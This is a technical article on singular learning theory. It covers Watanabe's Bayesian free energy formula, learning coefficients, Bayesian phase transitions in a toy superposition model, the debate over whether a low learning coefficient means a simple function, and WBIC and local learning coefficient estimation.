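# Bayesian free energy in singular learning theory, and whether it explains why simple solutions win

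## The free energy formula and what its terms mean

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe has developed it since the late 1990s. Its central result is a formula for the Bayesian free energy, which measures how well a model as a whole predicts a set of data. With n data points, the free energy is roughly nL_n + λ log n, where L_n is the loss of the best parameters and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly good parameters become scarce as the standard for "good" rises.

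Since 2023, a group of AI safety researchers has used this formula to explain two facts about neural networks. Large networks could memorize their training data, but training often produces simpler solutions that also work on new data, and networks sometimes change abruptly during training. The formula is a theorem about Bayesian inference, whereas engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small downhill steps on batches of data. The claim that the theorem also describes what SGD does is a hypothesis.

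### From likelihood to free energy

Suppose that n data points X_1, …, X_n are drawn independently from an unknown true distribution q. A model is a family of distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of its d parameters. In a neural network, w is the full list of weights. The likelihood of w is the probability that w assigns to all the data, p(X_1|w) × … × p(X_n|w). The empirical loss L_n(w), which ordinary training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the likelihood divided by n. The likelihood therefore equals exp(−nL_n(w)).

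A Bayesian statistician does not pick a single w. The starting point is a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters before any data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the rescaling constant:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral is the likelihood averaged over the prior, which is the probability of the data before a parameter is chosen. A lower F_n means a better model. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, splits the expected value of F_n into the entropy of the data, which no model can remove, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the model's averaged prediction. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they agree.

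The complexity penalty comes from averaging the likelihood over the prior. A model may have a parameter setting that fits the data very well and still have a high free energy, because settings that fit so well hold only a small share of the prior probability.

### The regular case

Classical statistics assumes a regular model. Different parameters must give different distributions, so that there is a single best setting w_0. The Fisher information matrix, which records how sharply the predictions change as the parameters move, must also have no flat direction. Under these conditions the loss near w_0 is a quadratic bowl and the integral is approximately Gaussian. It contributes a factor (2π/n)^(d/2), divided by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix. Taking minus the logarithm gives

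F_n = nL_n(w_0) + (d/2) log n + O_p(1)

where O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded, in probability, as n grows.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the middle term geometrically. Moving a distance r away from w_0 raises the loss by about r² per data point, or about nr² over n data points. The data can rule out a point only once nr² exceeds roughly one, so the plausible points form a ball with a radius of order n^(−1/2). In d dimensions the prior volume of that ball is of order n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of the volume is (d/2) log n. Each of the d parameters therefore adds (1/2) log n to the free energy, whatever it does in the model.

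### Why neural networks are singular

A model that breaks either condition is singular. The smallest neural network that does so has one input x, one hidden unit and two weights, and computes y = a·b·x plus random noise. Only the product ab affects the output, so the settings (a, b) = (2, 3), (1, 6) and (6, 1) make the same predictions, and no data can distinguish them. If the true y is pure noise that doesn't depend on x, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal, and these settings form two lines that cross at the origin. At the origin the loss is flat to second order in every direction, so no quadratic bowl fits it there.

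Larger networks have the same redundancy many times over. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, considers that kind of scaling symmetry fairly dull because it holds everywhere in the parameter space. He said in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview, that it matters more that different solutions have different amounts of freedom.

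### The learning coefficient and Watanabe's theorem

To measure that freedom, let K(w) be the KL divergence from the truth to the model at w, and let v(ε) be the prior volume of all parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. For small ε this volume has the form

v(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. In a regular model, the region K ≤ ε is an ellipsoid with a radius of order √ε, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Murfet's rule of thumb also covers many simple singular cases. If the loss near a solution looks like a sum of eight squares in a ten-parameter model, then λ is 8/2 rather than 10/2.

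Watanabe's theorem puts λ where d/2 stood:

F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

The reason is the same as for the ball. The likelihood at w, relative to the best parameter, behaves on average like exp(−nK(w)), which is near one where K is well below 1/n and near zero where K is well above it. The integral is therefore about v(1/n), and −log v(1/n) is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant.

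Turning this sketch into a proof is difficult because the loss on a finite sample fluctuates around its average, and near a singularity the usual way of normalizing the fluctuation gives zero divided by zero. Watanabe solved this problem with Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. The theorem provides new coordinates u in which K becomes a product of even powers, u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the prior volume element gains factors |u_j|^(h_j). In these coordinates the fluctuation is well behaved, and λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates that reach this minimum together.

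The theorem requires a compact parameter space and an analytic average loss, meaning that a power series describes the loss around every point. It also requires relatively finite variance, which means the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between w_0 and w must stay below a constant times K(w). This holds automatically if the model is regular or can represent the truth exactly. Otherwise it can fail, and Watanabe notes that the free energy then behaves differently. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for networks trained on real data. The value of λ also depends on the prior. If the prior is positive at the singular points, λ is below d/2, but Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, is zero there and makes λ at least d/2.

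For example, when the truth is pure noise, the two-weight network has divergence K(a,b) = a²b², up to a constant factor. This is already a product of even powers with k = 1 and h = 0 for both coordinates, so both ratios equal 1/2, giving λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For a regular two-parameter model with K(a,b) = a² + b², the substitution a = u, b = uv turns K into u²(1 + v²) and adds a factor |u| to the volume element. The ratio for u is (1 + 1)/2, so λ = 1 and m = 1. With a uniform prior on [−1, 1]², the two models compare as follows.

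| | Regular: a² + b² | Singular: a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| Best parameters | one point | two crossing lines |
| λ | 1 | 1/2 |
| m | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the prior with K ≤ 1/10,000 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| Penalty at n = 10,000, constants left out | 9.2 | 2.4 |

Both models have two parameters, but near-optimal settings are about 700 times as common in the singular one. Multiplicity accounts for a good part of the gap between their penalties. The λ log n term alone would give the singular model a penalty of 4.6, and the log log n correction, which comes from multiplicity, lowers it by 2.2.

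### Energy and entropy

The name "free energy" comes from statistical physics, and the correspondence is exact. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, Watanabe (2024) matches nL_n(w) to the energy of a state w, the posterior to thermal equilibrium, and the averaged likelihood to the partition function, the sum over states from which physicists derive the other thermodynamic quantities. In physics, free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, and entropy is the logarithm of the number of available states.

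The same reading works here at temperature one. The energy is nL_n(w_0), the total loss of the best parameters. The entropy is the logarithm of the volume of good parameters, log v(1/n), which is about −λ log n. Subtracting this negative entropy adds about λ log n to the free energy, so a larger λ means lower entropy and a higher penalty.

This penalty can also be measured in bits. Lau and colleagues explain that when m = 1, the learning coefficient is the number of extra bits needed to specify the good region when an already small error tolerance is halved. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) turn this into a theorem about data compression in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. A sender transmits a description of one distribution from the model, to a precision of about 1/n, and then the data encoded with that distribution. Distributions that fill more of the parameter space get shorter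 descriptions. If the model contains the true distribution, the message exceeds the ideal length by the same penalty as in the free energy, λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a bounded remainder.

In this theory, therefore, a solution is simple if it tolerates a great deal of imprecision in its weights. The number of weights alone does not determine this. The formula also does not establish whether such solutions are simple in the everyday sense, as short rules that a person could state.

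### Two quantities with similar names

Watanabe's F_n differs from the variational free energy, which is the objective in many methods of approximate inference and in the free-energy principle, Karl Friston's theory of perception and action. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) writes the variational free energy as −log p(o), where o is an observation, plus the KL divergence from an approximate posterior to the true one. That divergence is never negative, so the variational free energy is an upper bound on F_n, which is exactly minus the log probability of the data. The two are equal only when the approximate posterior matches the true one. Watanabe reports that in singular models the variational free energy has a different coefficient on log n, so results about λ do not carry over to it.

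The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) estimates F_n from a fitted model by adding (d/2) log n to the total loss at the best fit. For a regular model, the error stays bounded as n grows. For the a²b² network, the BIC penalty is 9.2 at n = 10,000, while the correct penalty is about 2.4, and the error grows with n. Replacing d/2 with λ repairs the formula, but λ has to be estimated because it depends on the unknown true distribution.

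### What λ has to do with generalization

The learning coefficient also governs how well a Bayesian predicts new data. The Bayesian prediction averages p(x|w) over the whole posterior, and the generalization error G_n is the KL divergence from the truth to that average. Its expected value is

E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n)

where o(1/n) stands for terms that shrink faster than 1/n. The link to free energy is short. The predicted probability of the next data point, given the first n, is the probability of n + 1 points divided by the probability of n points. Expected generalization error is therefore the expected rise in free energy from one more data point, less the entropy of the truth. The term λ log n rises by about λ/n at each step. (This is a heuristic, since the remainder terms could also change by an amount of order 1/n; Watanabe's proof works from the posterior directly.) In the worked example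 the singular model needs only half as much data as the regular one for the same expected error.

This is the strongest reason to think that the formula bears on why large networks generalize, but it applies only to a prediction averaged over the posterior. Nobody can compute that average for a large network, and SGD produces a single parameter setting instead. The distinction matters most in singular models. Watanabe shows that the excess loss of the single best-fitting parameter can depend on the largest random fluctuation anywhere in the set of optimal parameters, and he counts this as a reason to prefer the Bayesian average.

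The result also assumes that the model can represent the true distribution. If it cannot, and relatively finite variance still holds, the error is λ/n plus the mismatch between the true distribution and the best available parameter, so it levels off at that mismatch as n grows. The result also describes behavior at large n. Murfet told Filan that in his group's experiments on a small network, the constant-order term of the free energy, which includes the prior's weight on each region, was big enough to matter at the sample sizes they used.

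Watanabe points out that the model and prior that minimize free energy are in general different from those that minimize generalization error.

### From Watanabe to AI safety

Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, traces the learning coefficient to Watanabe's papers of 1999 to 2001 and his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Neural networks were among Watanabe's original motivations. For two decades, though, the field was small and based mostly in Japan. Its researchers worked out λ one model at a time for mixture models, matrix factorizations, Boltzmann machines and shallow networks. Statisticians outside the field did adopt some of its practical tools, including the free energy estimate that Watanabe introduced in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012).

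Murfet came to the theory as an algebraic geometer looking for a way into deep learning. He recalled in the interview that when he first opened the 2009 book, he thought its premise could not be true and put it away. He later returned to it, and some time after that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to ask what the theory could offer AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Murfet first answered that it had nothing to offer.

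He changed his mind as he read more about the problem. By mid-2023 he had sketched a research program modeled on developmental biology. If Bayesian learning moves through distinct phases, training might too, and researchers could study a network's internal structure by watching it form. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students developed the idea under the name developmental interpretability, and a week of lectures that summer introduced it to the wider AI safety community. Hoogland and van Wingerden work at Timaeus, a research organization that has since produced much of the work in this area. Murfet later joined them there.

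Murfet called the proposal, as it stood in mid-2023, quite speculative because so little connected the Bayesian theory to SGD. It has since become mainstream in the field. Watanabe devoted part of his 2024 review to alignment and cited the new work. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, covers the local learning coefficient (the version of λ for the neighborhood of one solution) as an interpretability method.

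## How the posterior chooses between solutions

Watanabe's theorem gives the free energy of a whole model, but the same mathematics also applies to individual regions of the parameter space. Comparing the free energies of these regions shows which kind of solution holds most of the posterior probability within a single network. This comparison concerns Bayesian inference and does not involve training by SGD.

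### Local free energy

Divide the parameter space into a finite number of regions, called phases, so that one kind of solution dominates each. Let w_α be the parameter with the lowest average loss in phase α. The integral that defines F_n then splits into a sum of integrals, one for each phase. If the theorem's conditions hold within a phase, minus the logarithm of its integral is

F_n(α) ≈ nL_n(w_α) + λ_α log n + c_α

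This is the local free energy. The local learning coefficient λ_α is λ computed only in the neighborhood of w_α, with excess loss measured from w_α. The term c_α collects everything that grows more slowly than log n: the multiplicity correction, the prior probability of the phase and a bounded remainder. Most applications treat c_α as constant, although it is not exactly so.

Adding the phases back together gives F_n = −log Σ exp(−F_n(α)). The largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, so

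F_n ≈ min over α of [nL_n(w_α) + λ_α log n + c_α]

With k phases, replacing the sum by its largest term changes F_n by at most log k. Each phase's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F_n(α)), so a lead of ten units of free energy means odds of about 22,000 to one. Researchers call this concentration internal model selection, because the quantity that statisticians use to choose between separate models also ranks the solutions inside one model. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) expresses it as the log-odds between two phases:

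log [P(α)/P(β)] ≈ n[L_n(w_β) − L_n(w_α)] + (λ_β − λ_α) log n + (c_β − c_α)

The size of a phase enters only through the last bracket. Murfet has stressed this to correct a common misreading, that the formula favors whichever solution occupies the largest region. At large n, the important quantity is how quickly the volume of good parameters near the solution shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens.

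### Solutions with equal loss

Suppose two solutions have different weights but make identical predictions. Their losses are equal on every dataset, so the first bracket is zero. The odds in favor of the solution with the lower λ then grow as n raised to the difference in λ. If the difference is 1.5 and n is 10,000, the odds are 10,000^1.5, or a million to one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

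The prior can delay this outcome but not prevent it. According to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), the prior affects the odds only through the ratio of its densities at the two parameters, which does not change with n. With the same difference of 1.5, a thousand-to-one prior preference for the other solution would be cancelled at about n = 100.

λ decides between two solutions with the same average loss only if they make identical predictions. If their predictions differ, their total losses on any one dataset differ by a random amount of order √n. That amount grows faster than the λ log n term, so for large n the choice depends on random variation in the data.

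*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies how to infer a computer program from examples of its inputs and outputs. It allows a small probability of misreading each entry in the program's code, which turns the discrete set of programs into a continuous parameter space. Two correct programs have the same loss but can have different learning coefficients, so the posterior can distinguish between two algorithms that compute the same function.

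If the learning coefficients are also equal, the posterior comes to favor the solution with the higher multiplicity, but very slowly as n grows. In the two-weight network with divergence K = a²b², every optimal point has λ = 1/2, but the multiplicity is 2 at the origin and 1 everywhere else, so the posterior concentrates at the origin in the limit. The square where both weights are below 0.1 in size holds 1% of the prior. At n = 10,000 it contains about 18% of the parameters with K ≤ 1/n, and its share reaches half only when n passes ten million.

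### Solutions with unequal loss

Now suppose that β fits better than α but has a higher learning coefficient. The advantage in loss grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only as log n. With few data the simpler, worse-fitting α can hold most of the posterior, and with enough data β must overtake it. This switch is a Bayesian phase transition. If the constants are equal, it happens at the critical sample size n that solves

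n / log n = (λ_β − λ_α) / (L_α − L_β)

where L_α and L_β are the average losses of the two solutions. If β has both the lower loss and the lower λ, and its constant is no worse, there is no switch, because β leads from the start.

The posterior's choice therefore depends on loss as well as simplicity. *Patterning* (2026) describes internal model selection as a preference for simpler solutions, which is correct for the case it considers, where λ is used to compare alternatives with equal loss. When the losses differ, the outcome depends on the sample size n. Murfet and Troiani note that a program that gets some answers wrong can outweigh a correct one at small or moderate n if its λ is low enough. As n grows, the posterior moves to the solution with the lowest available loss, however complex it is.

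In a series of such switches, each later switch increases λ more for the same reduction in loss, because n/log n increases with n.

### A test on a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) report an early test of these predictions in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Superposition means storing more features than a network has dimensions. The toy model, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and then outputs a reconstruction of all six. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b is a list of six biases, so the model has 18 parameters. Each data point has only one nonzero input, chosen at random, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

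Each column of W represents one input and can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero. In the 6-gon, all six arrows have the same length and point to the corners of a hexagon. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the model ignores the sixth input.

The learning coefficient λ here is half the number of directions in which the loss is steep. Rotating the 6-gon leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 of the 18 directions are steep and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. The 5-gon can also be rotated, and the two coordinates of its unused arrow and that arrow's bias can vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 steep directions and λ = 7. The 5-gon is therefore simpler, but it fits less well, with a loss of 0.06874 compared with 0.04819 for the 6-gon.

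With only the two main terms, the predicted switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon is at about n = 445. Chen and colleagues add a constant to account for the prior. Under a standard normal prior, parameters far from zero are less probable, and the 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases. This adds an extra 2.75 units to the 6-gon's free energy and moves the predicted switch to n = 601.

The researchers checked the prediction by sampling from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. For each sample size n, they generated ten datasets and drew about 3,000 parameter settings per dataset. They classified each setting by the number of corners of the polygon around its arrows and by the number of positive biases. Between n = 600 and n = 700, 6-gons became more common than 5-gons among the samples.

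The switch is more gradual than the term "phase transition" suggests. With the constants that Chen and colleagues used, the odds are ten to one for the 5-gon at about n = 470 and ten to one for the 6-gon at about n = 730. In between, the posterior is a mixture of the two phases, as *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes such transitions in general. Probability shifts from one polygon to the other without passing through intermediate shapes.

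The match between 601 and the observed range is also less exact than it looks. The likelihood that Chen and colleagues state has a factor of 1/2 in front of the squared error, but they omit it when calculating the losses. Restoring it halves the gap in loss and roughly doubles the critical sample size.

| Terms included | Losses as tabulated | Losses with the factor of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| nL and λ log n | 445 | 1,010 |
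| Also the prior's constant | 601 | 1,317 |

If the sampler used the likelihood as written, the formula with the prior's constant predicts a switch at about twice the observed sample size. Other constant terms, such as the steepness of the loss around each polygon, could explain the difference, but they would have to favor the 6-gon by about 5.8 units, twice the prior's contribution. Chen and colleagues did not calculate these terms and say they are not well understood. They also warn against concluding much from the comparison below n = 400, where the samples become hard to classify.

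The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of the switch, and its predicted location to within a factor of about two. An asymptotic formula cannot be more precise than this when the constants are unknown and log n is only about six. Murfet regards the formula's accuracy at finite n as an empirical question. He has said that it works surprisingly well at low n, but that it is still an open question whether it is useful for language models trained on realistic amounts of data.

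### Whether a low λ means a simple function

The formula favors regions with a low λ. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in late 2023 that this does not imply a preference for simple functions that generalize well. Large networks can fit randomly labeled data, so their redundancy does not stop them from representing functions that generalize badly. A theory must therefore explain why they find good functions from little data relative to the range of functions they can express. Singular learning theory explains this only if regions with a low λ correspond to simple functions, which depends on the parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights.

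Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Given the single data point (1, 1), the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. The constant is intuitively the best guess, but Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because a product of several weights can be zero in many ways and representing x⁴ means setting the longest products to zero.

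The details do not quite work, because λ does not differ between the solutions. If x = 1 is the only input that ever occurs, λ is 1/2 at every solution. If the inputs vary enough to distinguish the polynomials, and each polynomial in turn is the truth, every coefficient contributes 1/2 whether or not it is zero, so all five functions have λ = 5/2. Only the multiplicity differs. It is 7 for the constant and 11 for x⁴, so the bias that Skalse described is real but appears in the log log n term.

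Consider the smaller model f(x) = a³ + bx⁴. If the true function is the constant 1, the loss near the solution is quadratic in both weights, so λ = 1. If the true function is x⁴, the error in a³ contributes a⁶ to the loss, which adds 1/6 to λ instead of 1/2, so λ = 2/3. By the λ/n law, a Bayesian using this model needs less data to learn x⁴ than to learn the constant.

Murfet was unsure which polynomial in an early version of Skalse's example had the lower λ, but he agreed that someone could build a model with the property Skalse wanted. He then separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all, when criteria such as BIC would penalize it heavily. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from gaps such as the large-n limit and the difference between SGD and the posterior. The second is why neural networks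 in particular generalize on the data people actually give them. He agreed that the theory does not answer this, and that some popular accounts had led readers to think it did.

Other commenters defended the link between λ and simplicity in networks. One called the polynomial example pathological because its symmetries are much the same everywhere, whereas a network's parameters have more freedom to vary without changing the function when that function is simple. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. If two neighboring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function, so a simpler function leaves more directions free in parameter space. Another commenter gave the example of a network with four hidden units fitting data from a network with three, where the spare unit lowers λ. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected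 that λ already depends on the parameter-function map, so the theory does account for it.

Skalse accepted that λ and simplicity are probably correlated in neural networks, but noted that the theorem does not imply this correlation. He also argued that once one assumes the parameter-function map favors simple functions, the rest of the theory is unnecessary. Murfet replied that the theorem reduces the question of why networks generalize to why λ is low for networks on natural data. This reduction is progress if researchers can measure or derive λ, but it does not yet explain why networks generalize.

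### Learning coefficients and description length

The usual formal measure of a function's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal computer. Skalse's preferred explanation of generalization, which is close to this idea, is that simple functions occupy far more of a network's parameter space than complex ones, so training is likely to find them. Louis, a physicist at Oxford, and his students have studied the simplicity bias of networks in terms of Kolmogorov complexity.

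Murfet compares Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information needed to specify a program outright, with λ, which measures the information needed to make an almost correct parameter slightly more correct. A program's length is a fixed number of bits, whereas the free energy term λ log n grows with n because more data justify more precision in the weights. This term also depends on the model, so two architectures can rank the same functions differently.

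Urdshals and colleagues compressed the openly available Pythia language models, at sizes of up to 6.9 billion parameters and at many points in training, and found that models with higher estimated λ were harder to compress. For quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the relation was close to linear over much of training. This connects λ with the compressibility of the weights, but not with the length of the shortest program that computes the same function.

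Even for programs, λ can depend on more than length. In the model of Murfet and Troiani, the loss near a correct program behaves like the square of the probability of a wrong output. If a single misreading of one entry in the code can make the output wrong, that probability is proportional to the error rate ε, the loss grows as ε², and the entry on its own contributes 1/2 to λ. If it takes two misreadings, the loss grows as ε⁴ and the contribution falls to 1/4. A program that corrects its own errors can therefore have a lower λ than an equally long program that does not, so simplicity as measured by λ includes robustness to errors.

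In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) looks for a more exact connection through Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian learning over all programs. The total prediction error of Solomonoff induction, in bits, is at most the length of the shortest program that generates the data, plus the randomness in the data that nothing can predict. Bushnaq proves a similar bound for Bayesian learning with neural networks. For any setting w of the weights and any tolerance ε, the total error on N data points is at most the error of w itself, plus Nε, plus the number of bits needed to locate the region of parameter space whose functions are within ε of w's.

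That last term replaces program length. It resembles the volume that defines λ, but it requires the functions to agree on every possible input, not just on average over the training distribution. This stricter requirement lets the bound hold even when the data change after training, a case Watanabe's results do not cover.

The bound would tie networks to Kolmogorov complexity if every short program also had a short description in the weights. Bushnaq thinks this does not hold for every architecture and gives polynomials, which Skalse also uses as an example, as the likely case where it fails. It may hold for architectures that can simulate a general-purpose computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, but Bushnaq tried and failed to prove this.

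## WBIC and the measurement of the learning coefficient

To use the free energy formula on a real network, researchers need a value for λ. For most networks nobody has derived one, so they estimate it by sampling. These methods measure properties of the Bayesian posterior, and SGD's only role is as the usual way to find the weights at which to measure.

### Why nobody computes F_n directly

The integral in F_n is hard to estimate by drawing settings at random from the prior and averaging their likelihoods, because the settings that dominate the integral hold only about n^(−λ) of the prior probability. With n = 10,000 and λ = 5, about one draw in 10^20 would land on one of these settings. With λ = 1,000, it would be about one in 10^4000.

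Sampling from the posterior finds good settings but doesn't measure how much of the prior they occupy. A Markov chain uses only the ratio of probabilities between two settings, so it never computes the rescaling constant that defines F_n. Statisticians can estimate the constant by sampling from a long series of distributions between the prior and the posterior. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe describes the computation this method requires as huge and proposes WBIC, an estimate that requires less.

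### One temperature instead of many

The distributions in that series are tempered posteriors, proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w))φ(w). The inverse temperature β sets the weight of the data: β = 0 gives the prior and β = 1 the ordinary posterior. Let

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Then F(0) = 0, because the prior integrates to one, and F(1) = F_n. The derivative F′(β) is the average of nL_n(w) over the tempered posterior, written E_β[nL_n]. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives

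F_n = ∫₀¹ E_β[nL_n] dβ

F_n is therefore the mean of the curve E_β[nL_n] between β = 0 and β = 1. The slope of this curve is minus the variance of the total loss, so the average total loss falls as β increases, and it equals F_n at exactly one value of β, denoted β*.

The value of β* depends on the data and the truth, but the theory locates it approximately. Weighting the data by β is roughly like having nβ data points, so F(β) is about nβL_n(w_0) + λ log(nβ). Its derivative is

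E_β[nL_n] ≈ nL_n(w_0) + λ/β

The average total loss matches F_n ≈ nL_n(w_0) + λ log n when β = 1/log n, which is about 0.11 for n = 10,000. WBIC is the average total loss at this β. Its formula doesn't contain λ, so we can compute it without knowing the true distribution.

### How far off WBIC is

Watanabe proved that

WBIC = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n + U_n √(λ log n / 2) + O_p(1)

where U_n is a random variable with mean zero, and with variance below one if the model can represent the truth. For λ = 5 and n = 10,000, the penalty λ log n is 46 and the random term has a standard deviation of at most 4.8. This term vanishes in regular models and in some singular ones. WBIC also lacks the log log n correction.

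The bounded remainder contains a bias. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, identified it as the singular fluctuation, which is β/2 times the sum, over data points, of the posterior variance of the log-likelihood. The title refers to the log marginal likelihood, which is −F_n. WBIC overestimates that quantity, so as an estimate of F_n it comes out too low. Imai's experiments, with signs reversed to give F_n, show the size of the error:

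| Model | Reference value of F_n | WBIC | WBIC with Imai's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine strength from density, n = 42 | 310.1 | 308.1 | 310.1 |
| Pine strength from adjusted density, n = 42 | 301.7 | 299.3 | 300.8 |
| Mixture of two normal distributions, n = 200 | 288.8 | 287.8 | 288.4 |

Much of WBIC's bias cancels in model comparisons. The exact free energies of the two pine models differ by 8.4, and the WBIC estimates differ by 8.8.

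The difference between WBIC-style averages at two temperatures can also be used to estimate λ, because nL_n(w_0) cancels. Watanabe tested this on linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of three, using 100 datasets of 500 points. The average estimate was 13.44 with three hidden units and 16.53 with six hidden units, while the theoretical values are 13.5 and 17. Selecting the model by WBIC gave the correct number of hidden units for all 100 datasets.

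Statisticians still use WBIC to choose between models. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (Zhou, Ng and Zhang, 2026) applied it to inferring cause-and-effect graphs when hidden common causes make the model singular. In one example, BIC gave a better score to a graph with a true link missing, because it applied the full penalty for a parameter that was redundant at that point. WBIC gave the two graphs nearly the same score, which is reasonable because they produced the same distribution.

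WAIC, Watanabe's other criterion, estimates prediction error instead of free energy. It uses the ordinary posterior at β = 1 and adds a variance correction to the training loss of the Bayesian prediction. In regular models WAIC reduces to the Akaike information criterion (AIC), just as WBIC reduces to BIC.

### From the whole model to one solution

WBIC averages over the entire parameter space, but comparing phases requires λ at a particular solution w*. Lau and colleagues keep the sampler nearby by adding a penalty for distance, so that it draws from

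p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where γ sets the strength of the pull toward w*. Rearranging the WBIC formula then gives their estimator of the local learning coefficient (LLC):

λ̂(w*) = nβ [average of L_n near w* − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n

Suppose n = 10,000 and the average loss of the sampled weights is 0.0046 higher than the loss at w*. Then nβ is 10,000/9.21, or about 1,086, and λ̂ is about 5.

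The estimator resembles older measures of flatness, which perturb the weights by a fixed amount and record the rise in loss, except that the loss determines how far the weights spread. In a steeper quadratic direction, the loss rises faster but the weights spread less. These effects cancel, so every quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to the estimate however steep it is, while a completely flat direction contributes nothing.

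For large networks, Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. The sampler starts at w*. At each step it moves downhill on the loss of a small batch of data, moves back toward w* in proportion to γ, and adds Gaussian noise whose variance matches the step size. The researchers discard an initial stretch of steps and average the batch losses over the rest. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of SGD. On a small ReLU network, the estimates agreed with those from a slower sampler that used all the data at every step.

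If the sampler's steps are too small or too few, it doesn't spread out fully and λ̂ is too low. If the steps are too large, numerical errors inflate λ̂ or the run diverges. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets γ so that the samples cover the volume of the minimum without reaching its neighbors. A very large γ overrides the loss, and λ̂ becomes an ordinary flatness measure. A small γ lets the sampler escape to a region with lower loss than w*, which can make λ̂ negative, although λ never is. λ̂ can also be negative because w* wasn't near a local minimum. In their experiments on image classifiers, Lau and colleagues removed the negative and divergent runs by hand and reported that such runs were rare.

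The estimator's convergence also lacks a proof, because Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded region and the Gaussian pull makes distant regions unlikely without excluding them. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator still converges to λ(w*) for suitable γ.

### Tests against known values

The main test of λ̂ uses deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. These networks compute only linear functions, but their parameter spaces are highly singular, and Miki Aoyagi derived their learning coefficients in 2024. Lau and colleagues compared λ̂ with theory on more than 500 randomly generated networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. However, the two quantities were not exactly comparable, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all optimal solutions, while Lau and colleagues measured λ̂ at a random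 one.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, closed this gap by constructing solutions whose local λ they could calculate. They tested five samplers on networks with up to 100 million parameters for the most degenerate solutions and about 10,000 for more typical ones. Plain SGLD did poorly. Many of its runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero, and it underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions. The best sampler was a version of SGLD that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, as the RMSProp optimizer does. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions in the right order, although it overestimated λ at typical solutions.

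The RMSProp version also failed more visibly. On a small language model, where the true λ is unknown, too large a step made it return an error value, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. Many published estimates come from plain SGLD, so errors in them may be hard to notice.

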